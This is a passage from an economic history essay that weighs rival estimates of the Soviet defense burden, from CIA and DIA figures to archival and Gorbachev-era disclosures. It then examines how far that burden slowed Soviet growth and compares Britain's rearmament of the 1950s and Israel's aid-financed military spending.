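About 90 percent of the 1976 increase came from a better understanding of ruble prices and costs, and about 10 percent from the discovery of larger programs. Applying that 10 percent to the 1975 figures gives only 2 to 3 billion rubles of military activity that the CIA had previously missed, or roughly half a percentage point of GNP. The CIA still judged Soviet forces to be as strong as before, but it concluded that they used far more of the country's resources than it had thought, and so that Soviet industry was less efficient at making weapons.

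The agency attributed the revision to a "large body of new information." This included a report that the Soviet government itself counted 50 billion rubles of defense spending in 1970, far more than the CIA's figure. The agency maintained that its own work on prices would have led to the revision anyway, but its critics did not believe this. Even before the revision, Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, then head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), had told a congressional subcommittee that the Soviet Union had consistently been spending 15 percent of GNP on defense and that the earlier estimates had been wrong.

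The next increase in the estimate, from 11–13 percent to about 14 percent, also came mostly from changes in measurement. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the National Security Council, put defense at 13 to 14 percent of GNP in 1970 prices for every year since 1965, including all the years in the 1978 assessment. Spending in 1984 was more than 78 billion rubles in those prices. Working backward at the agency's growth rate of about 3 percent a year gives about 63 billion for 1977, compared with 53 to 58 billion in the 1978 assessment. Slight differences in definition don't explain the whole gap. By 1985, CIA analysts had revised the cost of almost every Soviet weapon, and studies of maintenance and military manpower had raised the estimates further.

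The CIA's estimate was about a percentage point higher in current prices, because the agency believed that costs had risen faster in the defense sector than in the rest of the economy. By this measure, defense took 14 to 16 percent of GNP by the early 1980s. One of the 1985 papers gives a higher figure of "about one-sixth", or nearly 17 percent.

In April 1989 a joint CIA and DIA report put the defense burden at 15 to 17 percent of GNP, or 110 to 125 billion rubles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*. Some real growth in the burden probably contributed to this figure. Noren writes that defense spending accelerated for three years after Gorbachev came to power in 1985, while GNP grew at only about 2 percent a year. If defense grew two percentage points faster than GNP for three years, a burden of 15 percent would have risen to about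 16. The CIA had also begun to use 1982 prices, which raised the ratio slightly for all years.

The defense burden showed no trend even though defense spending, in 1970 prices, roughly doubled between 1965 and 1984. *USSR* (1987), a CIA paper on trends in Soviet GNP, reports that GNP grew by an average of more than 4 percent a year from 1960 to 1975. When the economy slowed after that, growth in defense spending slowed too. The CIA was late to notice the slowdown in defense spending. Until 1982 it assumed that defense was still growing by 4 to 5 percent a year, and it then found that weapons purchases had been level since about 1975.

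### The rival estimates

Most alternatives to the CIA's figure used Soviet published statistics, because outside scholars had no access to secret counts of weapons. Harrison collected the main estimates for 1980 and expressed them as shares of an official Soviet GNP of 619 billion rubles.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | % of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| DIA, high | 107 | 17.3 |
| William Lee, high | 106 | 17.1 |
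| DIA, low | 96 | 15.5 |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2 |
| William Lee, low | 93 | 15.0 |
| Dmitri Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1 |
| Soviet budget, on the basis disclosed in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9 |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9 |
| Soviet budget, as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8 |

William Lee, a former CIA employee, started with the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted everything that seemed to go to civilian users, and treated the remainder as weapons. With this method, a small percentage error in total output or civilian use becomes a larger one in the estimate for weapons. If output is 100 and civilian use is 70, an error of 5 percent in civilian use changes the estimate for weapons by almost 12 percent. But the idea was sound enough to worry Soviet officials. A 1937 document in the archives shows that they knew published industrial figures could reveal the volume of arms production.

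Lee and the economist Steven Rosefielde were the CIA's harshest critics, and both accused it of helping Soviet disinformation. Yet their estimates of the burden were close to the agency's; Rosefielde's for 1977 was 16.5 percent of GNP. They disagreed with the CIA more about what the money had bought. Rosefielde thought the agency mistook improvements in weapons for price increases and so missed much of the growth in Soviet military strength.

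SIPRI's figure of 48.7 billion rubles was much lower. It came from a family of methods that took the published defense budget as the cost of soldiers' pay and upkeep and added parts of other budget items to cover weapons and research. It almost exactly matches the figures Moscow later disclosed, but probably because both relied on subsidized prices, so the match doesn't show that they captured the full cost. SIPRI also published higher figures in a collection of studies, *The Soviet Defence Enigma*. Foyen, in *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, reported the collection's conclusion that real spending was probably five to seven times the official figure of barely 2 percent of GDP, which implies a burden of roughly 10 to 14 percent.

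Igor Birman, who had directed planning in Soviet factories before emigrating in 1974, disputed the CIA's figures for both military spending and the size of the Soviet economy. The burden measured in dollars depends heavily on the size of the economy. In the early 1980s the CIA estimated that Soviet defense would have cost about 15 percent more than American defense, which by its count took 7 percent of American GNP. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, as the CIA assumed in *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* (1975), the Soviet burden in dollars was about 16 percent. If it was only a third of the size, the burden was about 24 percent. However, dollar prices exaggerate the cost of conscripts, so even if the Soviet economy was much smaller than the CIA assumed, the burden in rubles may not have been that high.

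The Committee on the Present Danger, a Washington group that campaigned for larger American defense budgets, put the share at 23 to 25 percent. Given the 1980 figures above, that would require defense spending at least 50 percent higher than the CIA's estimate, or a GNP more than a third smaller than the official one. A combination of smaller errors could produce the same result, but all of them would have to understate the share.

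### The figure that Gorbachev released

In March 1989 the Soviet defense minister was still saying that the military received 3 percent of GNP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. On May 30 Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles, or between 8 and 9 percent of GNP. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, Gorbachev's military adviser, told reporters that this figure included everything and that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending."

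The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet arms negotiator, give reasons to doubt the defense spending figure that the Soviet Union released in 1989. In April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, the party official responsible for the defense industry, proposed constructing an acceptable figure instead of publishing the actual one. He wanted it to include the 20 billion rubles already published and to give a share of GDP that compared suitably with Western countries. The 1989 figure met both conditions, putting the Soviet burden at 8.4 percent of GDP, against 5.9 percent for the United States.

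Akhromeev had opposed disclosure because he feared that the true figure was too low for anyone to believe, and that the government would then have to explain how it could buy weapons and soldiers so cheaply. This suggests that the military's own payments were modest. But the economy still had to supply the steel, engineers and young men, whose value the accounts understated because prices and pay were low.

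The subsidies that Steinberg identified account for most of the difference between Moscow's figure and the CIA's. Adding the 44.7 billion rubles of subsidies for 1988 to the 77.3 billion that Moscow disclosed for 1989 gives 122 billion, or 13 percent of official GNP. Official GNP included sales taxes that were not a cost of production. Removing them, using the CIA's adjustment for 1982, raises the share to between 14 and 15 percent.

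Steinberg consulted Soviet statisticians and former defense industry managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, and could not reach a total above 133 billion rubles for 1989. The CIA thought the total could be as high as 130 to 160 billion, or 14 to 17 percent of official GNP, and suspected that the Soviet government did not know the full extent of the subsidies. These totals fit Harrison's judgment in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths* that the disclosed figures were probably better than a half-truth.

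### Evidence from the archives

Records available since 1991 have done more to explain the deception than to establish how much the Soviet Union spent on defense. In 1999 Iurii Masliukov, a former head of Soviet state planning, and Evgenii Glubokov published a series of defense budgets based on privileged access to official data. Their 1980 figure of 48.9 billion rubles confirmed the 1989 accounting method but still valued weapons at the prices the military paid. They also listed items that most countries leave out of a defense budget, such as investment in arms factories and stockpiles for wartime mobilization. Adding these raised the 1989 burden from 8.6 to 10 percent of GNP.

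A much higher figure comes from a document whose authenticity remains uncertain. In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a secret report dated January 1981 and signed by a regional party official named Konoplev. The report listed Soviet defense allocations in 1980 as 165.6 billion rubles. Harrison removed construction, pensions and the rent of foreign bases to fit international accounting rules, which left 138.1 billion rubles, or 22 to 25 percent of GNP depending on how GNP is valued.

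Harrison found several reasons to treat the report's figures with caution. The report assigns exactly 40 percent of five years' spending to maintaining the armed forces, 25 percent to weapons, 10 percent to research and 10 percent to construction. Actual spending is unlikely to divide so evenly, so someone probably calculated the ruble amounts from rough percentages. The spending that the report adds to the disclosed budget is also in an unlikely category. The best-documented hidden cost was the subsidy on weapons, but the report's average for weapons purchases, 37 billion rubles a year, is close to the 35 billion disclosed for 1989. The largest difference, about 38 billion rubles a year, is in maintenance.

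Julian Cooper, a specialist on the Soviet defense industry, suggested that the report's compilers might have used something like American relative prices, which would have inflated the cost of soldiers. Harrison considered this possible but found nothing in the document to support it. He scored the report 21 out of 40 on four tests of authenticity, no better than chance, and suspended judgment.

Other sources for a burden of 20 percent or more are also weak or use a wider definition of defense. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that on taking office he found military spending to be 20 percent of GNP, not 6 percent. He never explained the figure, and nothing released under his government supports it. Steinberg's final estimate was 20 to 21 percent for 1987 and 1988, but it included costs such as mobilization preparations and foreign aid, some of which a normal definition would exclude.

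No archival discovery has shown the CIA's later estimates to be badly wrong. The agency stopped producing them after the Soviet collapse. Firth and Noren, who had worked on the estimates, defended the method in their history *Soviet defense spending* (1998). Their judgment is not independent, but combining Steinberg's subsidy figures with the disclosed budget, a different method, gives nearly the same result.

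### The range by period

The evidence supports a Soviet defense burden of about 13 to 17 percent of GNP in the 1970s and 1980s, with 15 percent as a reasonable central figure. Estimates below 10 percent leave out most of the subsidies. A figure of about 20 percent is defensible if we count preparations for wartime mobilization and other indirect costs, but it is not comparable with the American figures for the 1950s, which exclude such costs.

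There is less evidence for the 1960s because most independent estimates begin later. In the CIA's final series, the share was already between 14 and 16 percent, and nothing in the rival estimates suggests it was very different.

The burden was higher in the early 1950s. The same series shows 24 percent in 1951 and 14 percent in 1959, which implies an average in the high teens for 1951 to 1960. Most of the fall came from demobilizing millions of servicemen after Stalin's death in 1953, while the economy grew quickly. These figures use 1982 prices, and prices closer to the time would lower them slightly.

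The range usually given for the whole Cold War, 15 to 25 percent of GNP, is therefore too high for most of it. At 15 percent a year, Soviet defense spending added up to about 150 percent of one year's GNP in each decade from the 1960s to the 1980s, compared with 108 percent of one year's GDP for the United States from 1951 to 1960.

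## What the burden cost the Soviet economy

The Soviet economy grew about 5 percent a year in the 1950s but only about 2 percent in the 1980s. In March 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said American policy had forced the country to divert resources from peaceful construction to defense, according to the CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1982). The speech was partly propaganda, but many people in the West also believed the military was holding back the Soviet economy.

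The Soviet defense burden changed little after 1960 while economic growth fell by more than half, so it is hard to attribute the slowdown to the burden alone.

| Period | GDP growth, % a year | Growth of GDP per head, % a year | Defense burden, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 24 in 1951, 14 in 1959 |
| 1960–70 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 14–16 |
| 1970–80 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 14–16 |
| 1980–89 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 14–16 |

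The growth rates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of GDP per head and from United Nations population figures, both collected by the blog Nintil. The defense burdens come from the CIA's final series.

The CIA estimated Soviet growth using methods that Abram Bergson and other American scholars had developed. According to Noren, official Soviet claims for industrial growth around 1960 were about two percentage points a year higher than the agency's estimates. Even the CIA's lower figures were impressive. The economist Ofer recalled in *Soviet Economic Growth*, a 1988 survey of Western research, that in 1961 Bergson did not rule out that the Soviet economy might soon overtake the American one.

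Estimates differ on when the slowdown came. Maddison's figures place most of it around 1970, as does the economic historian Robert Allen. In 1982 the CIA thought that growth had stayed near 4 percent for most of the 1970s and dropped to between 1 and 2 percent after 1978.

A constant defense burden makes a country poorer every year, but it does not explain why growth keeps slowing. Ofer thought the burden had risen, from possibly less than 10 percent of GNP in the late 1950s to between 15 and 17 percent in the early 1980s, which would make the slowdown much less puzzling. But these figures probably combine estimates made at different dates, and the CIA's final series, which uses a single year's prices, shows no such rise. Defense could still have done increasing damage if the resources it used became scarcer, or if the effects of lost investment accumulated.

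### What the military took

Soviet machinery plants made weapons, equipment for other factories, and household goods such as refrigerators, so a larger order for tanks left less capacity for machine tools. In 1975 the CIA estimated that the Soviet military took 20 to 30 percent of machinery output, while the American military normally took 10 to 12 percent. The agency sharply raised its estimates of weapons prices a year later, so the Soviet share was probably higher.

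The defense burden also affected industries outside arms production. During the 1970s tank production rose while production of railcars and locomotives fell. By the early 1980s rail transport was one of the three main bottlenecks, along with raw materials and energy, that CIA analysts blamed for slower industrial growth. The military was probably one cause of the railcar shortage, although these opposite production trends don't prove it. In September 1981 a mid-level Soviet official said the government had cut 2.4 billion rubles from the nonferrous metals ministry, or 15 to 20 percent of its planned investment for 1981–85, and intended the resources for the military.

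Defense also took most of the best scientists and engineers. A 1964 CIA study found that productivity growth in Soviet industry fell from nearly 5 percent a year in 1954–60 to about 2 percent in 1961–63, as military programs were expanding. The study listed the military's demand for scientists as one possible cause, along with the end of postwar recovery and aging equipment. A writer quoted by Nintil reports that civilian research and development grew substantially between 1959 and 1984. That counts against the idea that defense deprived civilian research of money, but civilian laboratories may still have had weaker staff.

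Soviet planners gave the military first claim on many goods, so civilian factories absorbed most of any shortfall, a loss that budgets do not record. Suppose a plant plans to make 100 electronic components, 60 for the military and 40 for civilian industry, but produces only 90. If both customers shared the shortfall in proportion, each would lose 10 percent. If the military receives its full 60, civilian industry gets 30 and loses 25 percent. The damage then spreads, because a factory cannot finish a machine that lacks one part.

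Households bore much of the remaining cost. Consumption, including public education and health care, fell from 64 percent of GNP in 1950 to 55 percent in 1980. Ofer estimated that this share was at least ten percentage points lower than in most countries, and that the difference went to investment and defense. Living standards still rose for most of the period because the economy was growing. When growth slowed, the government cut improvements in consumption first, and Ofer argued that this gave people less reason to work hard and slowed growth further.

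### Why the share of GNP can understate the loss

A defense burden counts each resource the military uses at its price, so it measures the civilian loss accurately only if that price reflects what civilians could have produced with the resource. Soviet prices often did not, and the military's share of some scarce products was far above its share of GNP. The CIA estimated these shares for 1970.

| Product or industry | Military share of output, % |
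|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | about 90 |
| Aircraft and shipbuilding | 75 |
| Electronics | 60 |
| Communications equipment | 50 |
| Numerically controlled machine tools | 35 |

Suppose a circuit has an official price of 100 rubles, and a machine tool that needs it could add 2,000 rubles a year to civilian output. If the military takes the circuit, the defense budget records a cost of 100 rubles, but the economy loses up to 2,000 rubles of output a year. In a market, factories would bid the price up closer to the circuit's value to them, and the defense budget would include the higher price. Soviet officials fixed the price and allocated the circuits themselves, so the recorded cost stayed low.

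The share of GNP can also overstate the loss, because Soviet military research and technical training, like their American counterparts, brought some benefit to civilian industry. The CIA also doubted that civilian managers would have used resources released by the military well, because the planning system gave them little incentive to do so. The share of GNP is therefore most likely to understate the loss of electronics and precision machinery, which civilian industry badly needed, and less likely to understate the loss of resources that it would have wasted.

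### How much growth defense cost

In 1966 the CIA estimated the effects of a 13 percent cut in Soviet military spending between 1965 and 1970 under an American arms control proposal. It found a relatively small effect on growth and a larger benefit for consumers. The small effect on growth is unsurprising, since 13 percent of a military burden of about 15 percent of GNP is only about 2 percent of GNP.

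By a rough calculation, a larger defense cut would have added less to growth in the early 1980s than in the 1960s. According to Ofer, the Soviet Union invested between 27 and 29 percent of its GNP every year from about 1960. With growth of 4.8 percent in the 1960s, each percentage point of GNP invested corresponded to about 0.17 points of growth. By the early 1980s, with growth of 2 percent, it corresponded to only 0.07 points. If the government had halved the defense burden and invested the 7 percent of GNP saved, growth would have been about 1.2 points higher in the 1960s but only 0.5 points higher in the early 1980s.

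This crude calculation overstates the gain by crediting all growth to investment, but it also ignores the extra value of scarce machinery and engineers and doesn't account for investment that only replaces worn-out equipment. It mainly implies that the growth lost to defense probably fell over time, because new investment was producing less. If so, the burden cannot be the main reason growth slowed.

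The CIA had similarly concluded in a 1970 paper that returns to new capital were "strongly diminishing" and that a higher investment rate might not even preserve existing growth. *Guns, Butter and Tools* (Becker 1982), a RAND overview of three studies of Soviet trade-offs, concluded that the military burden was real but that slower military growth would not cure the economy in the short run.

The best-known statistical test is by Easterly and Fischer (1995), in *The Soviet Economic Decline*. They compared countries and found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after controlling for investment and education, both of which were high in the Soviet Union. They then tested whether military spending helped explain the poor growth and concluded that it had "modestly contributed". In their working paper, they called the evidence tentative. Saul (2017) reviews the debate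 in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth* and describes the military result as not very significant.

Easterly and Fischer put most of the blame on a low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. The elasticity measures how easily an economy can use machines in place of workers. At an elasticity of 1, each doubling of capital raises output by the same percentage. At lower values, each doubling raises output by a smaller percentage than the last, because there are too few workers for the added machines. The figures below are for an invented economy with a fixed number of workers, where capital and labor start with equal weight.

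| Elasticity | Output gain from first doubling of capital | From second doubling | From third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 33% | 28% |
| 0.37 | 28% | 11% | 4% |

Easterly and Fischer estimated a Soviet elasticity of 0.37. They also found that productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labor and capital, grew at a steady 1.1 percent a year from the 1950s to the 1980s. On these estimates, falling returns to capital explain almost all of the slowdown. The estimates don't support the idea that defense gradually drained civilian industry of talent, because such a drain should have slowed productivity growth.

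Beare (2008) showed in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* that these estimates contained an error. Easterly and Fischer had let productivity growth differ by decade, but their equation made the level of productivity jump whenever a new decade began. Correcting this raised the elasticity to 0.75 and put productivity growth at 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s, 1.35 in the 1960s, 0.61 in the 1970s and −0.14 in 1980–87. That decline of about 3 percentage points is roughly four-fifths of the fall in GNP growth that Ofer reported. The corrected estimates were much less precise than the originals.

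Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted Beare's criticism but found that a modified model still gave a low elasticity, along with a strong decline in productivity growth. Saul obtained an elasticity of 0.69 with newer data on output and labor, so the original figure of 0.37 now looks doubtful. Falling productivity growth makes damage from defense more plausible, but poor planning, weak incentives and the growing difficulty of borrowing Western technology could also have caused the decline, and the equations cannot separate these causes.

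In his survey, Ofer also ranked defense as a secondary cause of the slowdown, alongside the growing complexity of central planning and weaker incentives for workers. He gave three main causes. The country was running out of workers and capital to add to production. New technology did not make up for this, and from 1970 productivity stopped growing or fell. The leadership's haste to catch up with the West also created bottlenecks and left little time for innovation.

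On this evidence, defense made the Soviet Union considerably poorer and slowed its growth somewhat, but falling returns to capital and weak productivity account for most of the slowdown.

### The squeeze of the 1980s

A steady burden can become harder to bear when growth slows, because the government has less new output to divide. The share of new output that defense takes is:

*defense share of new output = defense burden × growth of defense / growth of GNP*

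If defense is 15 percent of GNP and both grow by 4 percent a year, defense takes 15 percent of new output. If GNP growth falls to 2 percent while defense still grows by 4, defense takes 30 percent. If GNP grows by only 1 percent and defense, now 18 percent of GNP, still grows by 4, defense takes 72 percent.

In April 1982 the CIA forecast that Soviet defense spending would keep growing by 4 percent a year and might approach 20 percent of GNP by 1990. Defense would then take as much as three-quarters of each year's growth in output, up from about one-fifth.

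The agency used a model called SOVCON to estimate what this would mean for households. The model divided the economy into six sectors and assumed that factories could not switch between weapons and civilian machinery within a year. Analysts chose growth rates for GNP and defense, and the model calculated the allocation of labor and investment that gave households the most consumption. If GNP grew by 2 percent a year and defense by 4 percent, consumption per head would rise by less than 1 percent a year. If GNP grew more slowly, consumption per head would probably be falling by the middle of the decade. Because the analysts chose GNP growth in advance, the results measure lost consumption and cannot show how much defense slowed growth.

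The forecast was wrong about defense spending, which had already slowed, and the burden never approached 20 percent in the 1980s. In *Sitting on bayonets*, Becker (1985) considered technical delays, production bottlenecks and policy decisions as explanations for the slowdown, and concluded that economic problems lay behind it. The economy was therefore limiting defense at least as much as the reverse.

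### Did defense bring down the Soviet Union?

Some writers argue that military spending broke the Soviet system, especially once President Reagan's build-up forced Moscow to compete. Others argue that the system was already failing for other reasons, and that its decline left it unable to afford a military burden it had previously sustained.

The length of the effort counts against the first view. The Soviet Union carried a defense burden of about 15 percent for three decades, and a higher one in the early 1950s, when its economy was growing quickly. The damage could have built up slowly, but lost investment would mostly have left the economy smaller, and the growth estimates give little reason to think that the yearly damage was increasing.

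There is also little sign of a large Soviet response to Reagan. Nintil calculates that American military spending rose by 62.5 percent from its low point to its peak, while Soviet spending rose by only 12 percent. The Soviet figure is weak evidence because it is based on a constant burden of 18 percent from 1978 to 1985, which rules out any rise in the burden over those years. The CIA's estimates are better evidence, and they show only the three-year acceleration under Gorbachev, which probably added about one percentage point to the burden. Noren leaves open what part the United States played in that acceleration.

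If defense had been the main thing holding the economy down, the large cuts that began after 1988 should have brought some relief. Early in 1989 Gorbachev announced a 14.2 percent cut in military spending. Julian Cooper's estimates, as listed by Nintil, show the burden falling from 16 percent in 1988 to 14 percent in 1989 and 12 percent in 1990. By Maddison's figures, GDP fell by 2.5 percent in 1990 and 6.4 percent in 1991. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment (2000) argues that the usual figures exaggerate the fall in output from 1991 onward, but nobody has found a recovery in those years.

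This test is imperfect, because two years is too short for new investment to pay off and weapons plants could not quickly make consumer goods. The CIA had warned long before that military hardware has little in common with what households buy. Noren writes that Gorbachev changed priorities midway through a five-year plan and ordered factories to make a rushed switch to consumer goods. Machinery output fell, and cuts in state investment hurt the energy industry, which earned much of the country's foreign currency. The defense cuts therefore show only that reducing the burden could not rescue the economy in 1989, and a lower burden might still have helped in 1970.

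Other causes explain the final collapse more directly. World energy prices fell after 1985, and bad weather cost about 30 billion rubles of farm output between 1984 and 1987. Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign cut tax revenue and the supply of a major consumer good. By 1988 the budget deficit had reached about 9 percent of GNP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Partial reforms then weakened central planning before markets could replace it, and in 1991 the Soviet republics refused to fund the central budget.

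Defense spending did leave the government with less to spare when these shocks arrived. Military competition also helped to start the reforms. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* reported in 1988 that Soviet defense leaders accepted the reforms because they feared a backward economy would eventually weaken the armed forces. The wish to remain a military superpower may therefore have done more to bring down the system than the yearly cost of the weapons. The second view fits the evidence better overall, provided it includes this indirect effect.

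### What coercion made possible

The Soviet government could sustain its defense burden partly because it did not need households' consent. Becker (1981), in *The Burden of Soviet Defense*, attributed the long build-up mainly to the leadership's own priorities and doubted that foreign threats explained much of it. In 1975 the CIA found that Soviet leaders had kept military programs well funded even when growth lagged, and had not acted as though cost were a major factor in their decisions.

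Because the Soviet government controlled consumption, it did not have to raise taxes openly each time it wanted more weapons. Planners set wages, prices and the output of consumer goods. When households had more income than there were goods to buy, the result was queues and unspent savings instead of higher prices. Conscription and secrecy also helped the government avoid open tax increases.

This control had limits even before Gorbachev. In 1962, as defense spending accelerated, the government raised meat prices by 30 percent, postponed income tax cuts and reduced housing construction. But after the harvest failed in 1963, it bought 11 million tons of foreign wheat and flour because it did not want the population to bear the whole shortage. By 1979–81 the country was importing an average of 33 million tons of grain a year, much of it to produce the meat Brezhnev had promised. Soviet leaders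 could keep consumption low, but they thought it dangerous to let living standards fall.

Gorbachev then gave up some of the coercion that had helped sustain the defense burden. From the late 1980s people could complain openly about shortages, demonstrate and strike. Noren argues that this freedom amplified long-standing dissatisfaction at a time when incomes were rising faster than the supply of goods.

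## Britain, Israel and present-day Russia

Both superpowers had very large economies, and neither depended much on foreign lenders. The United States could also pay for its imports in its own currency. Most states lack these advantages. Britain after 1950, Israel after 1967 and Russia since 2022 still raised their defense burdens quickly and kept them high for years. But their smaller economies came under strain sooner, and in Britain and Israel a shortage of foreign currency limited defense spending.

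### Britain, 1950 to 1957

In February 1951 a Treasury minister told Parliament that defense would cost about £825 million in financial year 1950–51, or about 7 percent of national income (Hansard 1951). By then the Labour government had roughly doubled its three-year rearmament plan, from £2.3 billion to £4.7 billion. *Summer 1950* (Ellison 2025) gives these figures but misprints them as millions. A proof of the government's *Economic Survey* for 1951 put spending at £1.3 billion in 1951–52 and over £1.6 billion in 1952–53, which leaves about £1.8 billion of the £4.7 billion for the third year.

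The actual figures below are the sum of spending on the services and central defense in Statista's *Annual military expenditure of the United Kingdom from 1688 to 1968*, with each year taken to end in March. The shares are rough estimates based on an assumed rise in GDP from about £13 billion in 1950 to about £22 billion in 1957.

| Financial year | Planned, £ million | Actual, £ million | Actual, % of GDP |
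|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–51 | 830 | 777 | 5.5 |
| 1951–52 | 1,300 | 1,110 | 7.5 |
| 1952–53 | over 1,600 | 1,404 | 8.5 |
| 1953–54 | about 1,800 | 1,365 | 8 |
| 1954–55 | | 1,436 | 8 |
| 1955–56 | | 1,405 | 7 |
| 1956–57 | | 1,525 | 7 |
| 1957–58 | | 1,430 | 6.5 |

The minister's 7 percent is higher than the first share in the table mainly because it is a share of national income, which is smaller than GDP. Under wider definitions of defense, the peak is nearer 10 percent.

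The plan put pressure on Britain's balance of payments, the record of its dealings with the rest of the world. The most important part here is the current account, which is mainly exports minus imports. Leaving out income from abroad, it follows from the national accounts:

*current account balance = output − consumption − investment − government purchases*

If the British government buys £100 million more in weapons and nothing else changes, the trade balance worsens by £100 million. This is true even if British factories make all the weapons, because capacity used to build tanks cannot also build tractors for export. The country then has to borrow abroad or spend its reserves of gold and foreign currency.

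The planned increase between 1950–51 and 1952–53 was at least £770 million, or almost 6 percent of GDP. At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, it would have taken nearly all the extra output of those two years. The editor of *The Economist* warned that unless Britons worked longer or more efficiently, investment would have to shrink or the payments deficit would return. The socialist writer Hallas (1951) quoted this warning and added that engineering output in the first half of 1950 was already 79 percent above its 1938 level. Britain had very few unemployed workers to bring into the arms factories.

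The *Economic Survey* forecast that rearmament would have the heaviest impact on the metal-using industries, which also made the vehicles and machinery that earned much of Britain's export income. It also forecast that military demand for cloth would be especially hard on the cotton industry, another exporter. Defense building work was to rise from just over £80 million to £145 million in one year. Machine tools were another bottleneck. British makers raised their output by 30 percent in the first year of rearmament, but defense contractors still had to import almost £15 million worth in 1951 and £30 million in 1952.

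The government financed the first year of the arms program partly by raising income tax and charging patients for false teeth and spectacles, which the new National Health Service had supplied free. Aneurin Bevan, the minister who had founded the service, resigned in April 1951, arguing that industry could not carry out the program in any case.

Britain's balance of payments deteriorated first. The current account went from a surplus of roughly £300 million in 1950 to a deficit of nearly £400 million in 1951, and gold and dollar reserves fell by more than half between mid-1951 and the following spring.

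Rearmament was only one cause of the crisis. Defense spending rose by about £330 million in 1951–52, less than half the swing in the current account, and some of that increase came after the worst of the deterioration. The Korean War had also driven up world prices of wool, rubber and metals, and Iran's seizure of the British-owned oil industry forced Britain to buy more oil with dollars. But rearmament left Britain with little spare capacity to ease the crisis by exporting more.

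Winston Churchill's Conservative government took office in October 1951, cut imports, raised interest rates and spread the arms program over a longer period. Spending over the three years of the plan came to about £3.9 billion, some 17 percent less than Labour had intended, and the shortfall was larger after inflation. Between 1950 and 1952, civilian investment in vehicles, ships and aircraft also fell by about a fifth in real terms, and civilian investment in plant and machinery barely grew.

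Britain is one of the few clear cases of a state that tried to reach a planned defense burden and could not. The plan would have raised the burden to a little over 10 percent of GDP by 1953–54, but it peaked at about 8.5 percent.

Britain's defense burden stayed above its old level even after the cutback. It averaged about 7.5 percent over the seven years from 1951–52 to 1957–58, and cash spending in 1956–57 was almost double that of 1950–51. The balance of payments prevented a rapid rise to 10 percent but not a slower rise to a high, sustained level. Britain might have come closer to the original target over six years instead of three.

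The high burden still strained Britain's finances, because troops and bases abroad cost foreign currency every year and the pound remained weak. In 1957, after the failed Suez expedition set off another run on the pound, the government decided to end conscription and rely more on nuclear weapons. After that, the burden fell mainly because the economy grew. Cash spending reached £2,254 million in 1967–68, but by then that was only about 5 percent of GDP.

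### Israel's burden and American aid

Israel's defense burden was much heavier. World Bank figures in HistorySaid's *Israel Military Spending 1960s* put it at 9.4 percent of GDP in 1966, 15.4 percent in 1967, the year of the Six-Day War, and 19.1 percent in 1969. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973 it rose to 35 percent, according to JCFA, a Jerusalem research center, about two and a half times the American peak during the Korean War. In the World Bank series, the burden peaked in 1975 and had fallen to 16.2 percent by 1984, HistorySaid reports.

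*The Evolution of Israel's Military Expenditures 1960–1983* (1985) divides Israeli military spending into three flows: the domestic defense budget, American military aid, and arms purchases. By the early 1980s, aid, mostly American and partly in loans, paid for almost a fourth of the military system. At that rate, a country with a defense burden of 20 percent would have to fund only about 15 percent itself.

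Aid also eased Israel's shortage of foreign currency, the constraint that had stopped Britain. Israel bought its most advanced weapons in the United States with dollars. When a grant covers the purchase, the buyer does not need to earn those dollars through exports, and its factories and workers remain free for other uses. A country receiving aid can therefore exceed the limits set by both its own output and its exports.

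The aid relieved only part of the burden. Loans had to be repaid with interest in foreign currency. Dollars for jet fighters could not pay reserve soldiers or replace the civilian work they would have done. Dependence on aid also gave the donor a say in Israeli economic policy, which became important in 1985.

### Why the Israeli economy faltered

Israel grew very rapidly between 1967 and 1973, so a burden of 15 to 20 percent did not prevent growth in those years. After 1973 growth slowed and inflation accelerated. By the early 1980s the figures were alarming, as the Heritage Foundation's *Aid to Israel* reported:

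| | 1980 | 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Real GNP (1980 = 100) | 100 | 105 |
| Consumption (1980 = 100) | 100 | 120 |
| Net foreign debt | $17 billion | almost $24 billion |
| Inflation, annual rate | 100% | over 1,000% at the end of the year |

In 1984, Israel's inflation was about 400 percent. The government's deficit was more than $3 billion, or over 12 percent of GNP, which implies a GNP of about $25 billion. Net foreign debt was therefore close to a year's output.

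The defense burden does not explain all of this, because it roughly halved between the mid-1970s and 1984, while inflation rose from double digits to several hundred percent. Consumption also grew four times as much as output from 1980 to 1984. If consumption was about 60 percent of GNP in 1980, its growth took 12 percent of that year's GNP, while output grew by 5 percent. The difference had to come from lower investment, less spending on other things, or resources from abroad.

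Oil was part of the problem because Israel imported nearly all of it, and world prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and rose steeply again in 1979. *External Shocks and Domestic Response*, a 1984 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, tried to separate the effects of raw material prices and wages from those of government policy. Other middle-income countries borrowed heavily through the same shocks and kept growing. Israel already had too much foreign debt to do this, so it had to sacrifice growth and price stability.

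Israel's defense burden and the oil shocks made each other worse. Arms imports had added to the country's debt, which left it unable to borrow its way through the shocks. A country with the same defense burden but little debt would probably have fared better in the 1970s.

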